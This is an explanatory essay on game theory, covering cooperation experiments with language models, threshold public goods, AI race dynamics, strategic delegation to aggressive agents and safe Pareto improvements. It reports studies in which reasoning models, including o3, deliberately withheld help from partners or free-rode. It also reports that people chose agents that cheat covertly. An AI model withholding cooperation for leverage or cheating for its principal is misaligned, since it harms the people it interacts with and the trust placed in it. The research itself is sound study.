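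Radner's idea fits this pattern. If the other player names 200, naming 199 gains 4 cents, or 2 percent, with the small bonus and 79 cents, or 40 percent, with the large one. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, by Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, reports a later test that changed the two players' bonuses and penalties separately. Changing a player's own stakes accounted for the whole effect of changing both players' stakes together.

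### Models that reason more and share less

If cooperation depends on not thinking things through, players who think more should cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found this pattern in four families of AI models. They compared models that reason step by step with models that don't, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and of a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a pool, which the researchers double and split equally. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials.

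| | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking** | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

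Cooperation varied strikingly between model families as well as with reasoning. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, which isolates the effect of reasoning better. Its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it reasoned in 15 steps.

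In a single round, an advisor loyal to a player who cares only about their own payoff should recommend defection, so the reasoning models gave that player the better answer. Repeated games are a harder test. When Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions.

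o1 may not have been making a mistake. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain full contributions if players see at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, and o1 may have treated each round as the last.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute and could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and earned 39.8 per round, almost exactly the 40 they would have earned if none had contributed. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason step by step, contributed 18.7 and earned 46.8. If every copy had contributed all its tokens, each would have earned 52.

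o1-mini's explanations mentioned Nash equilibrium and free-riding much more often than those of the cooperative models. It seems to have applied an analysis that is right for a single round to a game with many rounds. But the prompts didn't give the models a goal, so a model that contributed generously wasn't necessarily failing to serve anyone.

### When better reasoning supports restraint

Among people, greater intelligence can have the opposite effect. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped players by intelligence and had them play repeated games with uncertain endings. The more intelligent groups came to cooperate much more in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect was strong in games where players had to weigh a gain now against losses later.

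These findings are compatible with the results for AI models because the games differ. A player who reasons well should defect in a single round but should often cooperate in a game that will probably continue, provided the rival is likely enough to reciprocate.

Newer models do roughly this. On average, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested achieved 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation in single-round games. When each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, they achieved 59 percent. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, the figure rose to 99 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well in the repeated games with and without step-by-step reasoning, so whether a model reasons before answering may matter less than it did in 2025.

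*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that reasoning models responded more to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones.

Cooperation that looks irrational may also reflect what the players know. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated about 90 percent of the time through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nobody had told them about the game's 15-round limit, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know when the game will end. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly described the limit as known, which would imply constant defection.

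More capable models don't always reason well about cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which models shared a goal and could help each other without losing anything. Some deliberately withheld help, and OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions. Withholding help was a mistake, since the task posed no social dilemma.

Recent models differ in whether they cooperate when the last round is known. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds given in the prompt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, sometimes even after a betrayal. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and defected in round ten.

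If a rival plans to race only in the tenth round, but would race sooner if the other firm did, a loyal advisor should recommend racing from round nine. With the two firms' payoffs, that earns 20, compared with 12 for racing from the start.

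## One contributor among many: pivotality and thresholds

A firm with a single rival can be sure that its choice matters, but one of a thousand contributors to a shared goal may doubt that theirs does. Whether an honest advisor should share that doubt depends on how the contributions combine.

In a linear commons, every contribution does the same small amount of good. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let groups of ten students buy poker chips for €0.10 each. A chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, including the buyer, so each purchase brought the group €0.50 but left the buyer €0.05 worse off. If nothing else is at stake, a loyal advisor recommends buying no chips, whatever the others do. Firms in the layoff model had the same reason to automate.

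Other goals have a threshold. A dike stops a flood only if it is high enough, and raising it further adds no protection. A contribution then matters only if it is pivotal, that is, if it decides whether the group reaches its goal. The advisor should recommend contributing if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of being pivotal, is greater than what the player gives up by contributing.

### The chance of being pivotal

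Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 to each player and contributing costs 2, with no refund if the group fails. Contributing is then worthwhile if the chance of being pivotal is above 20 percent.

If the goal requires *k* contributors out of *n* players, a player is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the chance of this when each of the others contributes with probability *p*:

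C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 of the other players.

With ten players, six needed and *p* = 1/2, the chance that one player's contribution is pivotal is 126/512, or 0.246. A contribution is worth 2.46 on average, more than its cost of 2, so the advisor recommends it. With 1,000 players and 501 needed, the chance is only about 0.025. A contribution is then worth 0.25, so the advisor recommends withholding it, even though the group could gain 10,000 at a total cost of 1,002.

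In the group of ten, an advisor should recommend contributing only if they expect *p* to be between 44 and 67 percent. If *p* is lower, the group will probably fail anyway, and if it is higher, the group will probably succeed anyway. When all ten advisors expect *p* to be 50 percent, all ten players contribute, so four contributions are wasted and every forecast is wrong. In the best equilibrium in which all ten players behave alike, each contributes with 67 percent probability, and the group succeeds about 80 percent of the time.

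In the group of 1,000, no value of *p* makes contributing worthwhile, so if all players behave alike, nobody contributes. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) found more generally in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* that equilibria in which players choose at random disappear as the group grows. Adding people can lower the chance of success even if the number of contributors needed stays the same. If six are needed, the formulas in Nöldeke and Peña imply that the chance falls from 80 percent with ten players to 47 percent with 22, and to zero with 23 or more.

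The decline is gentler if one contributor is enough. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann popularized this case in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several neighbors smell gas and any one of them could report it. With the same benefit and cost, each of two neighbors would have an 80 percent chance of reporting it, and nobody would report it 4 percent of the time. With ten neighbors, each would have a 16 percent chance of reporting it, and nobody would report it 17 percent of the time.

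### When exactly enough people contribute

Players can behave differently from one another. Suppose everyone knows which 501 of the 1,000 players are going to contribute. Each of the 501 is then certain to be pivotal, so withholding a contribution would save that player 2 but lose them 10. An honest adviser would tell each of them to contribute and the other 499 not to. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that in such games it is always an equilibrium for exactly the required number of players to contribute.

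This equilibrium requires great confidence in the other contributors. If each of them has a 99 percent chance of following through, the chance that all 500 do so is less than 1 percent, and the advisor recommends withholding. For the advisor to recommend contributing, each would need about a 99.7 percent chance of following through. In the group of ten, where a contributor depends on only five others, 72.5 percent would be enough.

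Now suppose that all 1,000 players contribute because each wrongly believes they have a one-in-four chance of being pivotal. Each gets 8. None of them is pivotal, since 999 others are contributing. If honest advisors tell every player this at the same moment, and each player expects the others to keep contributing, all of them withhold and each gets 0.

If the advisors instead speak to one player at a time and keep track of who is still contributing, the first 499 players stop and save 2 each. The next player's advisor sees that exactly 501 contributors remain and recommends continuing to contribute. The group saves 998 in total, whereas it is ruined when equally honest advisors speak to everyone at once.

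People can also underrate their influence. Suppose exactly five of the other nine players in the small group are going to contribute. A player who thinks the cause is hopeless will withhold, but will contribute if told the truth.

### What refunds can fix

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) separates two reasons a person might not help build a dike. They may fear that too few others will help, which would waste their effort, or hope that enough others will, which would make their effort unnecessary.

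Suppose players get their 2 back if the group fails. They no longer risk losing it in a failed effort, but they can still benefit from letting others reach the threshold. A contributor now gains 8 when pivotal and loses 2 only when the group would have succeeded anyway. In the group of ten, contributing is worthwhile at any *p* up to about 69 percent, so pessimism about the others is no longer a reason to withhold. In the group of 1,000, with *p* = 1/2, the expected gain from contributing is about 0.20 and the expected loss is about 0.95, so the advisor still recommends withholding.

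Refunds work better if people can choose how much to give. Suppose the group of ten needs to raise 12. If it raises exactly 12, every contributor is pivotal, because giving even a cent less would leave the group short. If offers total only 9, anyone could add 3 to gain 10. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) prove in *Provision of Public Goods* that every equilibrium of such a game that passes certain robustness tests is efficient.

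In one equilibrium that fails those tests, nobody offers anything, since no single player would pay 12 for a benefit of 10. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude it because an offer costs nothing if the group falls short and might succeed if others give by mistake. They also assume that everyone knows what the goal costs and what it is worth to everyone else. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that groups often give too little in every equilibrium if they don't know the cost when they contribute. Some patterns of uncertainty cause this even when the uncertainty is tiny.

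Tabarrok proposes that people who sign up to contribute to a project be paid if it fails. Suppose all ten players have to sign. If they do, each pays 2 and gets a benefit of 10. If any of them refuses, an entrepreneur pays 1 to each player who signed. Signing then earns 8 instead of 0 if the others all sign, and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. Signing is a dominant strategy, so a loyal advisor can recommend it without predicting what the others will do. But the entrepreneur has to be able to pay, and must know what the project is worth to people. If people value the project differently and only they know how much, it may fail. In one of Tabarrok's examples with a large group, it fails half the time.

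### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested the collective-risk game, a threshold game in which players give money to prevent a shared loss. Students played in groups of six. Each had €40 and could give up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group gave less than €120, its members risked losing everything they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

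The failures at 10 percent made financial sense. If every student gave an equal share of €20, each kept the other €20 for certain, but if nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep €36. At 50 percent, the two plans had the same average payoff. Failure clearly made the students worse off only at 90 percent, where giving nothing left each with an average of €4.

Barrett and Dannenberg added a threshold to their game with poker chips. Each of the ten players could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players first made nonbinding pledges about how many chips they would buy. If everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 and loses more than €15, so honest advice is to buy 15.

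Eight of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150. All ten did when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought an average of 77 chips, and nine of the ten had no chance of avoiding the loss.

An uncertain threshold makes each chip less likely to be pivotal. If the threshold can be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by 1/*R*. That is worth €15/*R* to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so it is worth buying only if *R* is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. With a range of 100 chips, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, which puts the players back in a prisoner's dilemma.

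Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line by varying the range.

| Threshold | Value of a decisive or extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145–155** | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
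| **140–160** | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135–165** | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100–200** | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Players mostly kept their pledges when keeping them was in their interest.

People gave more than was in their self-interest, especially over several rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a game much like Milinski's with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. In the equilibrium they calculated, a group gives $11.42 in total. Actual groups gave $101.40, close to the $106.67 that would have been best for the group. The experiment doesn't show whether the players overrated their influence or cared about each other. If they overrated their influence, a strictly honest advisor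 might have ended most of their giving.

### Technology with an unknown danger point

People can also use the small chance of being pivotal to excuse harm. A company may argue that its AI project adds little danger because others are building similar systems. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes this argument. According to the discussion of the post, how much danger a second project adds depends on the size of the risk. If two projects each carry an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the second adds almost one percentage point to the total. If each carries an 80 percent risk, the second adds only 16 points, but hardly anyone would want to start the first at that level of risk. The second project also adds less if both use similar technology and may fail for the same reason.

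*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models the extreme case, in which a single unknown threshold applies to everyone. Its historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Each player chooses a level *x*, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player's level passes the threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its own *x*ᵅ divided by the sum of everyone's *x*ᵅ. The larger *α* is, the more a small advantage in *x* raises a player's chance of winning.

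Only the most reckless player affects the risk. Anyone less reckless can match that player without adding danger, so a loyal advisor recommends doing so. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of recklessness, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. Whether that level can last depends only on the player who values the prize most, who has the strongest reason to exceed it. No player can make the group safer by holding back alone. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, an honest advisor recommends dropping them too.

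Polborn finds that extra competitors make the players more careful, provided that nobody values the prize at more than 1. A catastrophe that destroys every player harms each of them just as much however many there are, whereas the firms in the layoff model split the lost sales. A slight advantage is also less likely to win the prize against more competitors.

The effect is smaller than Polborn's numerical example suggests. If the prize is worth 0.1, *α* is 30 and risk rises in proportion to *x*, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent risk of catastrophe with two players and 21 percent with ten. But the formula only rules out gains from very small increases in *x*. If ten players each chose the *x* that produces the 21 percent risk, one that raised its *x* by a tenth would increase its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, which is worth the extra danger. When gains from larger increases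 are ruled out too, the lowest risk that ten players can sustain is about 34 percent. Making a small advantage less decisive reduces the risk much more, to under 7 percent with two players if *α* is 3.

### What an advisor who could find the threshold would change

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 would leave self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma, but narrowing it further to 10 would make full cooperation an equilibrium. An advisor could therefore give players a lot of accurate information without changing anyone's choice, until a little more information changed everyone's.

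Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of better information by narrowing the range of possible thresholds halfway through some games. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 42 percent with the original range of $0 to $240, and 90 percent in groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120. It was 38 percent when the range narrowed to $84–$156 and 61 percent when it narrowed to $108–$132, though the increase to 61 percent wasn't statistically significant. Groups given the $108–$132 range did contribute significantly more in the second half than groups that received no update. Most still stopped short of $132, although an extra $2 per player beyond an equal share of $120 would have removed all the risk.

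Learning the threshold can also end cooperation. Players in this game had $40 each and lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group failed. If they learned that the threshold was $230, an honest advisor would tell them to give nothing, because contributing an equal share would leave each of them with $1.67, while giving nothing would leave each with $4.

In Polborn's model, suppose two players know that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 340, with the prize still worth 0.1 and *α* again 30. At best, they both stop at about 142, with a 17 percent risk of catastrophe. If both learn that the threshold is between 200 and 240, they can both stop at 200, with more powerful technology and no risk.

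An advisor loyal to one player might not share that discovery. If only its player knows that 200 is safe, that player can go to 200 while the rival stays at 142, and is almost certain to win. But if the advisor finds that the threshold is between 110 and 130, its player needs the rival to know, because a rival at 142 would destroy them both. The rival would want proof, since a false warning could also help the advisor's player win.

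## Choosing an aggressive agent as a way to win

So far, each principal has acted on its advisor's recommendation itself. A principal can also let an agent play for it, and the best agent doesn't always share the principal's aims. In the commons game, a loyal advisor may recommend an agent greedier than its principal, because a rival that knows it will face such an agent will take less. Economists call this strategic delegation.

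*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960 with the idea that an agent with irreversible instructions commits its principal to a course of action. John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. They found that owners who want profit still pay managers more for extra output than that output adds to profit, so the managers act as if they wanted volume.

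### An agent that wants 12 more per unit

In the two-player commons game, a player that extracts *e* while the other extracts *t* earns *e*(60 − *t* − *e*). In equilibrium, each player earns 400.

Suppose the first player hires an agent that values each unit extracted at 12 more than its principal does. The agent maximizes *e*(72 − *t* − *e*), so its best reply is (72 − *t*)/2 instead of (60 − *t*)/2. If the rival knows this and plays for itself, the two levels must satisfy

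*e* = (72 − *t*)/2 and *t* = (60 − *e*)/2,

which gives *e* = 28 and *t* = 16. Total extraction is 44 and each unit yields 16, so the first principal earns 28 × 16 = 448 and the rival earns 16 × 16 = 256.

If both players hire such agents, *e* = (72 − *e*)/2, so each agent takes 24. Each unit then yields 12, and each principal earns 288.

| | Rival plays for itself | Rival hires an aggressive agent |
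|---|---|---|
| **Player plays for itself** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Player hires an aggressive agent** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Choosing an aggressive agent earns a principal 48 more if the rival's agent is not aggressive and 32 more if it is. Both loyal advisors therefore recommend it, and each principal ends up with 288 instead of 400. The choice of agent is a second prisoner's dilemma, in addition to the one that already kept the players from earning 450 each.

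The figure of 12 is where the principals would end up if they could choose any bonus. If one agent's bonus is *b* and the other's is *c*, the first principal earns

(60 + 2*b* − *c*)(60 − *b* − *c*)/9,

which is highest at *b* = (60 − *c*)/4. Against a rival that plays for itself, the best bonus is 15. Against a bonus of 12, the best reply is also 12.

### Why the rival has to see the agent

The whole gain comes from the rival cutting back from 20 to 16. If the rival can't see the agent and keeps taking 20, the agent takes 26, each unit yields 14, and the principal earns 364. That is 36 less than it would have earned by playing for itself.

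Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that contracts rivals can't observe don't change the equilibrium outcome if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and it is common knowledge that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting the agent to serve the principal. Rivals can't respond to a contract they can't see, so the principal may as well have the agent do exactly what the principal would do.

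The rival also has to believe that the agent's aims can't be changed. Once the rival has chosen 16, the principal's best reply is 22, which earns 484 instead of 448. The principal therefore has a reason to display an aggressive agent and then secretly tell it to be less aggressive. A rival that expects this will ignore the display. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. Whether announcing such a contract has an effect depends partly on how each agent's action changes the other's best reply.

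A mildly aggressive agent may be worthwhile even if the rival only sometimes sees it. Suppose a rival that doesn't see the agent expects the principal to play for itself, and the agent knows whether the rival has seen it. A bonus of 12 gains 48 if the rival sees the agent and loses 36 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being seen is above 43 percent. A bonus of 3 gains 18 or loses 2.25, so a chance of just over 11 percent is enough. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations where an agent helps even though rivals can't observe the arrangement, depending on factors such as repetition and the probability of observation.

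Katz thinks the conditions for his negative result typically fail. When they do, contract terms meant only to motivate an agent may also commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a salesperson on commission will compete hard for volume, and rivals who know how the trade pays its salespeople can expect this without reading the contract.

### When toughness provokes toughness

Choosing an aggressive agent works in the commons because the best reply to more extraction is less extraction. In price competition, the best reply to a price cut is usually another price cut, so the advice is to choose a less aggressive agent instead.

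Two firms share 40 customers and have no costs. Each firm's sales equal 20 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Each firm's most profitable price is (20 + the rival's price)/2, so both charge 20 and earn 400. An agent that values each sale at 12 more than its principal does would charge 12. The rival would respond by charging 16, and the principal would earn only 12 × 24 = 288.

A soft agent, one that values each sale at 12 less than its principal does, would charge 28. The rival would then charge 24, and the principal would earn 28 × 16 = 448. The rival would earn 576, but it could earn 640 by hiring a soft agent too. Loyal advisors therefore recommend soft agents to both firms, and both profit, while their customers pay 32 instead of 20. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, finds the same contrast. When owners choose their managers' incentives, quantity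 competition moves toward perfect competition and price competition moves toward collusion.

The three games used earlier to describe AI races differ in the same way. In chicken, with the payoffs given there, a principal whose agent will visibly race no matter what gets 7, because the rival would rather restrain and get 2 than race and get 0. If both principals send such agents, both get 0. In the stag hunt, the same agent would make the rival race too and get its principal 2, whereas an agent visibly committed to restraint would get its principal 4. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither kind of agent would help, because the rival races whatever the agent does.

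### Instructions that respond to other instructions

A more flexible instruction does help in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe one from earlier work that tells an agent to cooperate if the other side's instruction is identical to its own, and otherwise to defect. If both firms in the basic game give their agents this instruction, each gets 2. If one firm switches to any other instruction, its rival's agent races, and the firm that switched gets at most 1.

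The instruction also costs nothing if the rival doesn't reciprocate. Against an agent that always races, it earns 1, the same as racing would. A loyal advisor can therefore recommend it without trusting the rival, as long as each side can read the other's instruction and neither can change its own. The second premise of the argument for defection is then false, because one firm's choice of instruction affects what the other firm's agent does. The weakness of this particular instruction is that two firms that wrote the same policy in different words would race. (Handing both moves to a neutral third party is another way to link them.)

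Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove a much more general result in *Observable Contracts*. If the contracts between principals and agents are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium, under a strict definition that rules out empty threats. Observable contracts can therefore support mutual restraint, as well as make an aggressive agent useful.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

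In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides know what will happen without an agreement, but in chicken each may expect the other to back down. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that in that case no fixed deal will look good to both. Someone who expects to win won't accept a coin toss, and even someone who doesn't expect to win has a reason to pretend otherwise.

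Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing the agents' instructions so that no principal is worse off, however the agents would otherwise have played. They call this a safe Pareto improvement. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert with an army or to refrain. If both representatives demand it, the countries go to war.

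The countries can instead tell their representatives to raise no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table gives the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia.

| | With armies | What the representatives pursue under the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
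| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, whether that means backing down or going to war. If they go to war, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then happens one time in sixteen, and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The countries don't need to calculate this or agree on who would have backed down. Neither has to give up any toughness, so the proposal should appeal even to a country with an aggressive representative.

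The scheme requires public, binding instructions that apply only if the other side gives matching ones. Otherwise a country could secretly raise an army and take the desert from an unarmed neighbor, gaining 5 while the neighbor loses 5. The representatives must also want to avoid a harmless clash as much as a war, perhaps because their pay depends on it. In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents have no conflicting incentives of their own.

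The guarantee also holds only for a fixed choice of representatives. Once clashes are harmless, Aliceland gets 2 or 1 if it demands the desert and 1 or 0 if it doesn't. Aliceland might therefore appoint someone more aggressive, which could leave Bobbesia with 0 instead of 1. The countries would have to settle who represents them before changing the instructions.

Other versions don't require agents to pretend. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) has programs choose as they normally would and then replace a clash with a better outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players pay each other. In their version of chicken, two players who dare lose 9 each, two who swerve get 3 each, and a lone darer gets 5 while the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The players agree to write down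 their moves first and let those determine what they actually do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether both actually dare or both swerve, and each loses only 2 on average. Every payoff ends up halfway between its original value and 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

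### AI agents as commitments

An AI agent may be well suited to these schemes, because its principal can fix its instructions in advance and perhaps show them to a rival. But the rival also has to know that the running system uses those instructions, that no private instruction overrides them, and how the system behaves when it follows them.

A widely available model makes the last part easier, since both sides can test it. If its users can't retrain it, its behavior also commits them, much like the ordinary contract terms that Katz describes. The models in the earlier experiments differed greatly in how readily they cooperated, so a firm could choose one partly for its reputation among rivals.

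Commitments that are quick to make but slow to check could be dangerous. In chicken, two principals might each lock in an agent that always races, before either learns that the other has done the same.

### What people ask their agents to do

People who use artificial agents don't always choose selfish ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the 90 percent version of Milinski's collective-risk game, in which six players have 40 units each and a target of 120. Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five simple agents or programmed their own, then watched it play.

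| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| **People** | 8 of 12 |
| **Agents that people picked** | 13 of 15 |
| **Agents that people programmed** | 7 of 8 |
| **Three people and three agents** | 11 of 16 |

The groups of agents did better, but with so few groups, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The participants' choices of agent are more informative. They picked the agent that always gave the maximum more often, and the one that never gave less often, than a model based on how people had played the game themselves would predict. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent helps people stick to a plan instead of reacting when they feel betrayed.

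Participants couldn't show the others an agent before they chose theirs, so a stingy agent couldn't pressure anyone. If one player could visibly commit to giving nothing, the other five would each have to give 24 and would keep 16. They should do so, because they would keep only 4 on average if they gave nothing and the group failed. The holdout would keep all 40. With two holdouts, the other four should still give 30 each. With three, the others would have to give all 40, which would leave them worse off than giving nothing, so the group would fail. A loyal advisor would therefore want its principal to be one of the first two to commit.

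Payoffs were more unequal when agents played, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. (In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, 44 percent preferred an AI advisor and only 19 percent an AI that acted for them.) A follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found that people who delegated were more likely to contribute. VUB's summary, *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*, cautions that such agents can amplify social intentions but don't guarantee that the group succeeds.

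Early results from a larger project suggest the opposite. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis designed for 3,200 participants, who controlled their agents through rules, goals, training data or prompts. Delegation lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as chicken. It made people more generous only in a game where one player decides how much to give. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves.

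This may be partly because the games differ. Players in the collective-risk game lose nearly everything if they fail, so a generous agent can serve its principal's own interests there, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

In a negotiation, a rival can also respond to toughness by walking away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzes a large competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Prompts that emphasized dominance helped agents claim more of the value in a deal but had no significant effect on other outcomes, while warmth was crucial to success. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly and depended heavily on who wrote the instructions.

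People may not know how well their own agent bargains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded employees' belongings on their behalf in an office marketplace. Practical Ecommerce reports that results for the 69 employees differed between models, and that people with worse results didn't notice.

A principal can also get an unscrupulous agent without asking for one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people preferred agents that cheated covertly. In one set of studies, described in PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about half of participants stayed honest when they chose the data that trained their agent, compared with 12 to 16 percent when they only set it a general goal. A rival who read such a goal would see a request for good results but nothing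 about how to get them.

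## A shared advisor: correlated recommendations and mediators

So far, each player has had its own advisor or agent. Now suppose both players consult the same advisor, and each knows the other does. A shared advisor can coordinate its recommendations to the two players, which separate advisors can't do. This helps in chicken, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma unless the advisor can also make the players' moves for them.

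### Recommendations that fit together

In chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, each player gets 6 if both show restraint and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. If the players choose independently and use the same strategy, each shows restraint with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Each then averages 4.67, and both defect one time in nine.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses this game to show how shared advice can do better. The advisor picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual defection, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only its own part. Both players know how the advisor picks. If both follow the advice, each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

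Neither player has a reason to disobey. A player who hears "defect" knows that the other heard "restrain", because the advisor never recommends defection to both. A player who hears "restrain" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either word.

| Recommendation | What the other player will do | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | Restrain or defect, with equal probability | 4 | 3.5 |
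| **Defect** | Restrain | 7 | 6 |

The obedience constraint is the requirement that following each recommendation be the player's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals. Let *p*(*a*, *t*) be the probability that the advisor recommends *a* to one player and *t* to the other, and let *u*(*a*, *t*) be the first player's payoff if both obey. Then for every recommendation *a* and every alternative *b*,

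Σ *p*(*a*, *t*) × [*u*(*a*, *t*) − *u*(*b*, *t*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other player might hear. A pattern of recommendations that satisfies this for every player is a correlated equilibrium.

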